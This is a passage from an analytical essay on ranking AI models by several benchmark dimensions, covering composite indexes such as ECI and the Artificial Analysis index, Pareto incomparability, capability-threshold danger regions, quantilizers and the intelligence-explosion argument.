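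A front calculated from 80 data sets may differ from the front for all data sets of that kind, so the paper also provides a statistical test. The test starts from the assumption that some rival dominates the classifier and checks, for each rival, whether the data are strong enough to reject this. For the support vector machine (SVM), the data were strong enough at a strict significance level for four of the six rivals, but not for CART or logistic regression. This conclusion held even if up to seven of the 80 data sets came from an unrelated source. A second experiment used 62 data sets to compare classifiers on accuracy and its robustness to two kinds of noise. The test could not rule out that one of five established classifiers dominated the candidate, a new classifier that one of the paper's authors had helped to develop.

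The method requires results on individual tests, and someone must decide which measures have meaningful differences. It also treats the data sets as random draws from a larger population, but Jansen and colleagues note that we often don't know how a suite's designers chose them. The method avoids weighting the measures but still weights the tests, because each data set counts equally. A suite with 70 board games and 30 translation tasks effectively gives board games 70 per cent of the weight. The method can't help with the summary profiles of A, B, C and D, because with one result per system it is the same as Pareto dominance.

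It also doesn't aim to pick a winner. Jansen and colleagues recommend it for checking whether a new classifier could improve on the existing ones or is clearly inferior to one of them. The depth method that Rodemann and Blocher applied to partial orders instead looks for the most typical ranking across the tests.

Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, used the same approach to compare text written by people with text from a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B. They generated the model's text with five *decoding strategies*, which are rules for choosing each next word or part of a word from the model's probabilities. They scored each text on an automatic measure called Q\*Text, where differences have meaning, and on two human ratings that are only ordinal. They found that none of the five strategies was systematically better than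 the human text. The analysis avoids weighting Q\*Text against the human ratings, but it still depends on how Q\*Text combines its own three measures of how predictable, varied and coherent a text is.

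## How published AI capability scores combine and rank systems

Most published comparisons of AI systems go beyond a partial order and reduce each system's results to one number, so their publishers must decide, explicitly or implicitly, how much each kind of result counts. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a statistical model to combine results from dozens of benchmarks, and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index takes a weighted average of nine. The AGI score of Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adds up scores in ten equally weighted domains.

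### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Few models have a score on every benchmark, so a plain average would compare models on different tests. Epoch AI, a research institute, avoids this by using models with scores on several benchmarks to work out how hard each benchmark is. Its index (ECI for short) covers 41 benchmarks, and the calculation has three steps:

1. Epoch assumes that each model has a single capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness. Together they give the score to expect: expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−steepness × (capability − difficulty))).
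2. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that bring the expected scores closest to the real ones.
3. Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 at medium effort 150, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1, we would expect a model at 150 points to score 50 per cent, one at 160 to score 73 per cent and one at 170 to score 88 per cent. Two anchor points define the interval scale, so a gap of 2 points is a tenth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

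The index has no list of weights, but some benchmarks still count more than others. If the fit minimizes squared errors, a benchmark's influence on a model's estimated capability is proportional to steepness × p × (1 − p), where p is the expected score. The product p × (1 − p) is 0.25 at an expected score of 50 per cent and 0.02 at 98 per cent, so a benchmark that the model has nearly solved has about a thirteenth of the influence of an equally steep one that it has half solved. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's flagship model of September 2026 scores 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems. Steep benchmarks have the most influence, but only over a short range of capability, because, as Epoch AI points out, models saturate them quickly.

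Epoch's choice of benchmarks determines the remaining weights. If a quarter of the 41 benchmarks tested mathematics, mathematics would have very roughly a quarter of the influence. The choice matters for the top models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164, while Astra's 170 on the mathematics benchmarks is a record.

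If two models have been scored on the same benchmarks and we hold the benchmark curves fixed, the one that dominates can't get the lower ECI, because raising any score either raises the best-fitting capability or leaves it unchanged. But the index also ranks models scored on different benchmarks, which can't be tested for dominance because they have no common profile of scores.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

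Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests commercial models, runs all the evaluations in its index itself, so it has no missing scores to fill in. Version 5 of the index, released in October, weights four categories equally (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

| Category | Evaluation | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | multi-week office projects | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | workflows across business software | 5% |
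| | GDP.pdf | questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | changes to real software projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | tasks in a command-line terminal | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | research workflows in a terminal | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | research-level physics | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | factual knowledge, and admitting ignorance | 15% |
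| | HLE-Diamond | expert-level exam questions | 10% |

Most of the nine scores are percentages, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, the kind chess players get from their wins and losses. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A gain of 100 Elo points therefore raises the index by 100/2,000 × 15 = 0.75 points, the same as a gain of 5 percentage points on FrontierCode 2.0 or 15 on GDP.pdf. The firm freezes a model's rating when the model enters the index, so models added later can't change it and cause a rank reversal.

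Individual evaluations also contain scalarizations, and not all of them work like an average. GDP.pdf credits a task only if the answer meets every criterion, so each task's score is the minimum of its criterion scores. Its 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria, or about 13 each. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 33.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 26.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1. If criteria were independent and equally hard, these scores would correspond to meeting about 92 and 90 per cent of them, so grading by task would turn a difference of less than 2 percentage points into one of 7.

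Dropping easy questions has a similar effect. The index uses only 40 of the 70 CritPt questions, because seven leading models had solved the other 30 in all five attempts. If two systems both solve those 30, the gap between their scores is 70/40 = 1.75 times as wide on the remaining 40 questions as on all 70. Giving the 40 questions a weight of 10 per cent therefore separates the two systems as much as giving all 70 a weight of 17.5 per cent.

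Artificial Analysis chose the weights in its general index, which it calls a more useful synthesis for comparing language models than any other metric, though it acknowledges that the index may not suit every use. It also publishes indexes for particular professions, with weights that depend on how often each capability comes up in the field's real tasks. In the finance and accounting index, agentic knowledge work gets 30 per cent of the weight and business knowledge gets 25 per cent. For someone choosing a model for a specific job, one of these indexes is a better starting point than the general one.

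### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists derived from human test results. The paper gives each of ten domains 10 points to emphasize breadth.

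| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Even with equal weights, the score depends on how abilities are divided into domains. Three of the ten domains cover memory, so memory gets 30 per cent of the weight. If we merged those three into one and weighted the resulting eight domains equally, GPT-5's score would rise from 57 to 65 per cent and GPT-4's from 27 to 29.

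GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 in the table, so it would rank higher under any positive weights. The total can still mislead readers about what a system can do. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a system that scores 90 per cent overall but zero for long-term memory storage, and so would in effect have amnesia. They recommend publishing the profile along with the total, which seems right for the other two indexes as well.

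### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

By late October 2026, the two highest models on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index were Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra with 57, both at maximum effort, the setting that lets a model work longest on a problem. These are the results that the firm published for both models at that setting:

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Ahead |
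|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 42% | 46% | Opus 5.5 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 63% | 59% | Astra |
| HLE-Diamond, reasoning questions | 78% | 78% | tie |
| HLE-Diamond, knowledge questions | 50% | 58% | Opus 5.5 |
| Cost per index task | $6.24 | $10.04 | Astra |

Neither model dominates the other. Opus 5.5 also has the highest score of all models on AA-Omniscience, while Astra has the highest on CritPt, with 72 per cent to Opus 5.5's 61. The table omits CritPt because Astra ran at high effort and Opus 5.5 at maximum effort.

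Some of these leads are too small to trust. If we treat every attempt as an independent draw, the typical random error in the gap is nearly 5 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 tasks with three attempts at each, and about 3.5 points on FrontierCode 2.0, while the gap on each is 4 points. On the 500 knowledge questions, the error is about 3 points and Opus 5.5 leads by 8. This calculation is rough because repeated attempts at one task are not independent and both models faced the same tasks. But it suggests that Astra has no secure lead on any benchmark in the table, so the case for calling the two models incomparable depends on Astra's lower cost. For a user who doesn't care about cost, the verdict should be "undecided".

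Opus 5.5's one-point lead over Astra on the index is hard to trace to any single strength. FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond together carry 40 per cent of the weight, and the two systems are 4 points apart on each. Relative to Astra, Opus 5.5 gains 0.6 index points from FrontierCode 2.0 and 0.4 from HLE-Diamond, and loses 0.6 on Terminal-Bench-Science. The rest of its lead comes from the other six evaluations and from rounding. If the index contained only the first three evaluations, Astra would lead whenever Terminal-Bench-Science had more than half of the weight.

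GDPx, a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November, shows a reversal of this kind. menow.fr's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* explains that it averages 11 domains with equal weights. Opus 5.5 came first with 12 per cent and Astra third with 9.6 per cent. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that Astra moves to first place when SemiAnalysis leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, because safety filters had lowered both models' scores there. Whether this exclusion is fair depends on the user, since a biologist who meets the same filters at work should want biology in the score.

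### Matching the test conditions

A comparison like the one above depends on how closely the systems' settings match. Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs about ten times as much per task, so one model name covers a range of profiles. Published scores can also differ for the same model on the same benchmark. Artificial Analysis reports 63 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives 68.1 per cent.

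The software around a model, its *harness*, can affect its score more than the choice of model does. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with a harness that rival developers cannot use, and 62.7 per cent with a neutral one. The harness also affects the gaps between models. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes results in which Astra led GPT-6.2 Sol, another OpenAI model released in November, by 1.8 points with the special harness and by 15.4 with the neutral one. In an average that included this benchmark, it would add more than eight times as much to Astra's lead over Sol if the neutral harness were used.

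Companies don't always compare systems under the same settings in their own announcements. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra ran at a lower effort setting than Fable, and that Astra's score covered 122 tasks while Fable's covered only 113. The lower effort setting should reduce Astra's score, but the missing tasks could shift the result either way.

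### One pair of models on several indexes

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out in the same week of September, and both have several composite scores. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put Astra 5 points behind Fable 5.1 on version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis' index. The two tied on version 4.3, which came out a few days later with harder tests. On version 5, the top three models had 58, 57 and 55 points. Fable 5.1 was not among them, so it had at most 55. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored models on work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects.

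| Score | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, version 4.1.1 | 61 | 66 |
| Artificial Analysis index, version 4.3 | 53 | 53 |
| Artificial Analysis index, version 5 | 57 | 55 or less |
| ECI | 166 | 164 |
| ECI, software engineering benchmarks only | 164 | 167 |
| Epoch's own work tasks | 65% | 65% |

In less than two months, Fable 5.1 went from 5 points ahead of Astra on one firm's index to at least 2 behind, because the firm changed the tests and their weights. The firm's stated reasons included preventing developers from training on public questions and replacing tests that had become too easy. Version 5 dropped three evaluations, GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR, and Astra had done worse on all three than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Dropping them probably helped Astra, but we would need Fable 5.1's scores on them to know how much.

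The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol also shows that models with the same index score can differ widely on individual measures. Both models had 61 points on version 4.1.1. Astra scored about 80 Elo points higher than Sol on AA-Briefcase and 6 percentage points higher on Humanity's Last Exam, and its *hallucination rate* (how often it gives a wrong answer when it should admit that it doesn't know) was 51 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for Sol. It scored about 80 Elo points lower on GDPval-AA and 2 to 3 points lower on several other tests. Artificial Analysis also plotted the index against resource use, and which model dominates depends on the resource. Astra dominates Sol on index score and output tokens (the units of text that a model produces), because it used about 10 per cent fewer tokens. Sol dominates Astra on index score and cost, because Astra was 75 per cent more expensive per task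 after a price rise.

The successors of the pair, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, split the composites in much the same way. Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index only at maximum effort, with 65 points, a figure that PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* also reports. One setting lower, thezvi finds the leading models tied at 62. The two are level on ECI. On GDPx, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first despite its poor results in software engineering. First place on an index doesn't mean that a model can do a given job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both models and four others on Epoch's tasks, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

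### The chance that two systems are comparable

Whether incomparability should surprise us depends on how closely the dimensions move together. With five independent dimensions, two systems are comparable only 1 time in 16. In a large group, this leaves a long list of candidates. Suppose 100 systems have independent random scores, and sort them by strength. The system in place *i* can be dominated only by one of the *i* − 1 systems above it, and only if that system also beats it on everything else. So its chance of being non-dominated is the chance for a random member of a group of *i* systems with one dimension fewer. Adding up these chances, one dimension at a time, gives the expected size of the non-dominated set:

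| Dimensions | Non-dominated systems out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 28 |
| 5 | 44 |

Real capabilities are not independent. Suppose that each score is the sum of a general level, which is the same on all of a system's dimensions, and a part specific to that dimension, and that both are normally distributed with the same spread. Any two dimensions then have a correlation of 0.5. Let G be X's lead over Y in general level, and let S₁ to S₅ be its leads in the specific parts. X dominates Y if G + S is positive on all five dimensions, which means that −G is smaller than every S. Since the normal distribution is symmetric, −G and the five S values are six independent draws from the same distribution, so −G is the smallest, and X dominates Y, 1 time in 6. Y dominates X equally often, so the two are comparable 1 time in 3.

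That figure is for two systems picked at random. People usually compare systems that are close to each other, which makes dominance less likely. The next table gives the chance that either system dominates the other, given the gap between their general levels, measured in standard deviations of the specific parts.

| Gap in general level | Chance that one dominates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% |
| 1 | 25% |
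| 2 | 66% |
| 3 | 92% |

With no gap, only the specific parts differ, so the chance of dominance is again 1 in 16. The same set of capabilities can therefore make it easy to rank old models against new ones but leave the current leaders unranked.

The correlation between dimensions depends on which models are sampled. Among children aged 5 to 15, running speed and reading skill rise together because both improve with age, but among ten-year-olds, knowing one helps little in predicting the other. Under the same assumptions, if the standard deviation of general levels is three times that of the specific parts, as it might be in a sample of models from several years, the correlation is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. If it is only half that of the specific parts, as it might be among the leaders of one month, the correlation is 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2. A high correlation in a sample that mixes years is therefore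 weak evidence that two models released in the same autumn will rank in the same order on different dimensions.

### Models of successive years

The evidence that dimensions rise together is strongest when comparing systems released years apart. GPT-5 came out more than two years after GPT-4 and scored at least as high on all ten domains of the AGI score. But the gains ranged from 7 points out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning to none for speed or either kind of long-term memory.

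*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe, a method that rates how much each test question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, on scales that run from 0 to 5 and beyond. The researchers applied it to 15 language models and about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks. A model's score on each ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half of the time, and the 18 scores make up its profile. Newer models generally scored higher than older ones, but not on every ability. For models such as GPT-4o, the profiles predicted success on individual new tasks with about 88 per cent accuracy. This is a good reason to keep profiles, because a single number can't show which questions a model will fail.

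In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the reliability of 14 models on two benchmarks for agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps). Their 12 measures covered consistency from run to run, robustness to disturbances, predictability of failures and severity of errors. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Because reliability did improve, a newer model may well dominate an older one. But someone who tracks only the success rate will overestimate how much better it has become at jobs where failures have serious consequences.

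*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by the nonprofit METR, reports how long a task AI systems can complete on their own at two success rates. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, succeeded half of the time on tasks that take a skilled person a little under an hour, and 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, the task lengths were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. The newer model leads at both rates, by a factor of about five at 50 per cent and less than two at 80 per cent.

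### Models of the same date

Among models of similar age, a model's rank on one dimension is a much poorer guide to its rank on another. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that explain most of the variation between models. The largest component roughly measured general capability. The next mostly separated Anthropic's models from the others, because Claude models did better on agentic tasks and worse on mathematics and vision than their general capability would suggest. Lee's figures for September 2026 fit this pattern, with Fable 5.1 ahead on software engineering and Astra setting the record in mathematics.

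Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index gives a picture of a single month. Six different models lead its nine evaluations.

| Model | Leads on |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | FrontierCode 2.0, HLE-Diamond, AA-Omniscience |
| GPT-6 Astra | Terminal-Bench-Science, CritPt |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AA-Briefcase |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | AutomationBench-AA |
| Muse Wonder Full | GDP.pdf |

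A model that leads an evaluation outright can't be dominated, so at least these six are in the non-dominated set. Even a large gap on the index doesn't guarantee dominance across the nine evaluations. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 12 points behind Opus 5.5 on the index and scores 34 per cent on Terminal-Bench-Science, where Astra gets 63, but it is first on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67 per cent. Some of the narrower leads might disappear in a second round of tests, as with Astra and Opus 5.5.

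METR's two horizons can also rank models released within days of each other in opposite orders. In November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes at a success rate of 50 per cent, compared with 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5. At 80 per cent, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had the longer horizon, at 32 minutes to Opus 4.5's 27. METR explained that Opus 4.5's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer, so it did comparatively well on long tasks and less well on short ones. On these figures, the two models are incomparable. But METR's range for Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and a 5-minute gap at 80 per cent is well within errors of that size, so it is safer to call this comparison undecided too.

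## Risk arguments that need no overall ranking

If Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are hard to rank against each other, ranking either against people looks harder still. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence is not a single dimension. In the version of his essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* on his blog, The Technium, he concluded that fears of a takeover by superhuman AI rest on assumptions without evidence and come close to religious belief.

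Kelly points out that no test ranks a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Squirrels remember for years where they hid several thousand acorns, which people can't do, but they are less intelligent in other ways. Calculators beat people at arithmetic, and search engines beat them at memory. Kelly expects future systems to exceed people on many dimensions, but he doubts that any one system will exceed them on all, because engineers always have to trade one dimension against another.

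*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, in effect appeals to dominance. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing, accurate hitting and powerful hitting, and every major league centre fielder is far better than the post's author at each of them. The players are therefore better centre fielders, however many dimensions the job has. The example shows that "smarter than" can have a clear meaning without a single scale, but not that machines are smarter than people in that sense. The post's author expects a long period in which each is ahead on some dimensions. A commenter adds that we know the component skills of centre field much better than those of intelligence, which matters because a single overlooked dimension can turn dominance into incomparability.

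Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to keep combining superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman performance in others. They also argue that a composite score cannot settle how generally intelligent such a system is, because if one model of general intelligence gives it a score of 3.56, another, about equally plausible model will give it a very different one.

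Kelly seems right that people and current AI systems are incomparable, but he moves too quickly from there to conclusions about the dangers. He points out that no industrial machine can beat an average person at everything, which is true, but a locomotive can still run a person over. Several arguments about the risks of AI similarly depend on only a few of a system's scores.

### Danger regions

A *danger region* is the set of profiles that we judge able to cause a given harm. Suppose the harm is shutting down a hospital's computer network, and a system could do this in either of two ways. It could find one rare flaw in the software, if it is precise enough and cheap enough to run for millions of attempts. Or it could break in step by step with ordinary methods, if it can handle many kinds of equipment and keep a plan going for most of a working day. We can write these as two entrances to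 the region, with invented pass marks:

- *precision entrance*: strength of at least 35 bits and efficiency of at least 6 tasks per kWh
- *reach entrance*: breadth of at least 50 environments and a horizon of at least 6 hours

| System | Strength and efficiency | Breadth and horizon | In the region? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 and 8 | 5 and 2 | yes, by precision |
| B | 20 and 4 | 60 and 8 | yes, by reach |
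| C | 15 and 2 | 50 and 4 | no |
| D | 26 and 5 | 20 and 3 | no |

A and B are incomparable, but both can shut down the hospital's network. We can conclude this without deciding which is the better optimizer or how many environments count as much as one bit. The test uses only a pass mark for each column and the order of the scores within it, so it would also work with ordinal ratings.

No weighted sum with a cutoff could mark out this region. The profile halfway between A and B, with 30 bits and 32.5 environments, is outside the region because it meets neither condition for entry. But its weighted sum is the average of theirs, so it reaches any cutoff that both of them reach.

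A more elaborate score can reproduce the region. Each entrance's result is the lower of a system's ratios of score to pass mark, and the system's overall score is the higher of the two entrances' results. B gets 1.20, A 1.14, D 0.74 and C 0.67, and a system is in the region if it gets at least 1. These scores don't rank B above A, because their order depends on the reference distribution. If a new reference distribution lowered every system's strength by 12 bits, the pass mark for strength would fall from 35 to 23. The same two systems would be in the region, but A would lead by 1.22 to 1.20.

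A region is *upward-closed* if raising any score never takes a system out of it. This region is upward-closed because both entrances above are minimum requirements. If all scores are whole numbers, a finite list of entrances is enough to describe any upward-closed region, by Dickson's lemma.

When the systems that can cause some harm form an upward-closed region, any system that dominates one of them can cause it too. So if B dominates C, a tester who has shown that B can't cause the harm doesn't need to test C for it. To find out whether any of the four systems is in the region, the tester only needs to test the non-dominated ones, A, B and D. But the tester can't infer anything about A from a clean result for D, since neither dominates the other.

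If X is in every upward-closed region that contains Y, X must also be at least as good as Y on every dimension. One such region consists of all profiles that score at least as high as Y on every dimension, so X must be in it. For two different profiles, X therefore dominates Y exactly when X is at least as dangerous as Y for every harm whose region is upward-closed.

Pass marks are choices, just as weights are, but they are less arbitrary because experiments or past attacks can prove them wrong. A pass mark is a claim about how much ability a particular harm takes, whereas an exchange rate between bits and hours depends on what a user wants.

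### When a higher score reduces the danger

For some harms, raising a score makes a system safer. System A fails after 70 per cent of disturbances. If a company used it to balance a power grid, many ordinary faults could make it fail, and its operators might not foresee how. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to make surprising errors that few people would make, even in domains where the systems have superhuman insight. Raising A's robustness from 30 to 60 per cent could take it out of the danger region for blackouts. The same change would make A harder to stop if someone used it for an attack.

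The simplest remedy is to define a separate region for each harm and, for accidents, to give lower robustness a higher score. Dominance then works as before, with the robustness column reversed. For example, B still dominates C, because they tie on robustness.

Reversing a column doesn't help if risk is highest in the middle of its range. Suppose operators closely supervise a narrow system, hand the power grid to one that handles most situations, and would be safe with one that handles all of them. The middle system is then the most dangerous, so we can't use dominance to determine which of two systems is more likely to cause a blackout.

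The region also leaves out anything that isn't in the profile, such as access to laboratories, money or networks. Kelly says that problems such as curing cancer need experiments as well as thinking, and the same is true of many harms. A system that could design a poison still needs someone to make it. The pass marks therefore hold only for a given level of access, and a developer who adds access may have to lower them.

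Testing whether a system has reached a pass mark is harder if its abilities are strange. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that failing a seemingly obvious task doesn't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that a high score on an IQ test doesn't show broad ability. A system that fails at something simple may therefore still be in a danger region.

### Thresholds in company rules and law

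Developers already use separate thresholds for separate harms. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had three main categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each had a High level, for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical level, for models that could open new ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 set one series of thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for automating AI research.

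Under such rules, a model can need strict safeguards because of one category, whatever its results in the others. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a weapons threshold. Anthropic did not have to decide whether Claude Opus 4 was more capable overall than other models.

The European Union's AI Act uses both a single number and a list of criteria to identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk based on criteria that include its size, training data, computing power used, benchmark results and number of users. The law gives these criteria no weights.

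Training compute puts all models on one scale, but it measures the resources used to train a model rather than what the model can do. Suppose one developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations and another trains an identical model with 0.8 × 10^25. Only the first model exceeds the threshold. Officials can use the list of criteria to designate the second model too, as well as specialist and generalist models for different reasons. But two officials who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether to designate a model, because the law doesn't specify how to weigh the criteria against each other.

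### A bound that depends on strength alone

Some arguments limit the harm a system can do without describing the rest of its profile. The best-known example is Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, described in *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A maximizer takes the action with the highest expected utility. A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution* of actions, such as the actions a person would be likely to take, ranks them by expected utility and picks one at random from the best fraction *q*.

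Taylor proved that if no action has a negative cost, the expected cost of using a quantilizer is at most 1/*q* times that of using the base distribution. The quantilizer samples from a fraction *q* of the base distribution, so it makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as the base distribution does. The expected cost therefore can't rise by more than the same factor.

Suppose a trader is equally likely to choose any of 10,000 plans, one of which would crash the market at a cost of $1 billion, while the others do no damage. The crash plan is the most profitable for the trader, so a system that ranks plans by profit puts it first.

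| Who chooses | Chance of the crash plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| The trader | 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 |
| Quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 | 1 in 100 | $10 million |
| Maximizer | certain | $1 billion |

The quantilizer's cost is exactly 100 times the trader's, the most the bound allows. If the crash plan had not been among the 100 most profitable, the quantilizer would never have chosen it.

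The bound depends only on *q* and the base distribution, so it is the same for a quantilizer that works in five environments and one that works in sixty. If we measure strength in bits relative to the base distribution, an action in the best 1 per cent has a strength of at least 6.6 bits, and each further bit we demand doubles the bound. A quantilizer that guaranteed B's 20 bits would need a *q* of about one in a million, so the bound would be about a million times the base cost. For A's 40 bits, it would be about a trillion times. The guarantee is therefore useful only for fairly weak optimization.

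According to the post *when to use quantilization*, whether quantilizing is the best strategy depends on the effects that the utility function leaves out.

| Possible size of hidden effects | Strategy with a useful guarantee |
|---|---|
| Losses of any size, but no gains | quantilizing |
| Gains of any size, but limited losses | taking the best action, or imitating the base distribution |
| Gains and losses of any size | imitating the base distribution |

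In the first case, no strategy has a better guarantee for the same limit on how much more likely an action can become. Any strategy that favours one action more strongly might favour the action with the hidden loss. Quantilizing must still gain enough utility to outweigh the added risk. If the base distribution has an expected hidden cost of $100, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could have an expected hidden cost of $10,000, so we can be sure that it beats imitation only if its actions are worth at least $9,900 more on average.

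The last case differs because hidden gains can cancel hidden losses in the average. Suppose the base distribution contains two equally likely actions, one with a hidden gain of $1 million and one with a hidden loss of $1 million. Its expected hidden cost is zero, but a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 might always take the harmful action and lose $1 million, which exceeds any multiple of zero. The post treats this case as the right model for fully general, autonomous tasks, since they can have very good or very bad consequences. It leaves open whether quantilizers would be useful for narrower tasks.

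Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires a particular choice every hour, and the system samples from the best 1 per cent each time. Each of those choices can become 100 times as likely, so the disaster can become 100², or 10,000, times as likely over a two-hour plan like A's, and 100⁸, or ten thousand trillion, times as likely over an eight-hour plan like B's. To keep the factor at 100 over eight hours, the system would have to sample from the best 56 per cent each hour, and so would optimize only weakly. Sampling once from the best 1 per cent of complete eight-hour plans would restore the bound, but someone would first have to specify a safe base distribution for complete plans.

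If people almost never hand a job over to a maximizer, a quantilizer whose base distribution imitates people will rarely do so either. If people do it with a probability of one in a million and *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer does it with a probability of at most one in 10,000. This answers the objection that a system designed to accept good results might build a maximizer to get them. MIRI acknowledges that the method depends strongly on how one specifies the base distribution.

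### An explosion in one capacity

The best-known argument for expecting extremely capable AI seems to need the kind of scale that Kelly rejects. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed any person in all intellectual activities would be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

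The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, showed how to state the argument without the notion of intelligence. It needs only a capacity G, such as programming ability, and a capacity H that we care about, such as the ability to do science or wage war. G must be *self-amplifying*. This means that people can build a system with more of G than they have, and that among the systems that follow, having more of G brings at least a proportionate increase in the amount of G that a system can build into its successor. If people can build a system with 1.1 times their own level of G, the argument runs as follows:

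1. The first system has 1.1 times as much G as people have, so it can build a system with at least 1.1 times as much G as people can build.
2. Its successor therefore has at least 1.1² times the human level, and the *n*th system at least 1.1ⁿ times.
3. If nothing prevents the systems from using this ability, G reaches 100 times the human level by the 49th generation.

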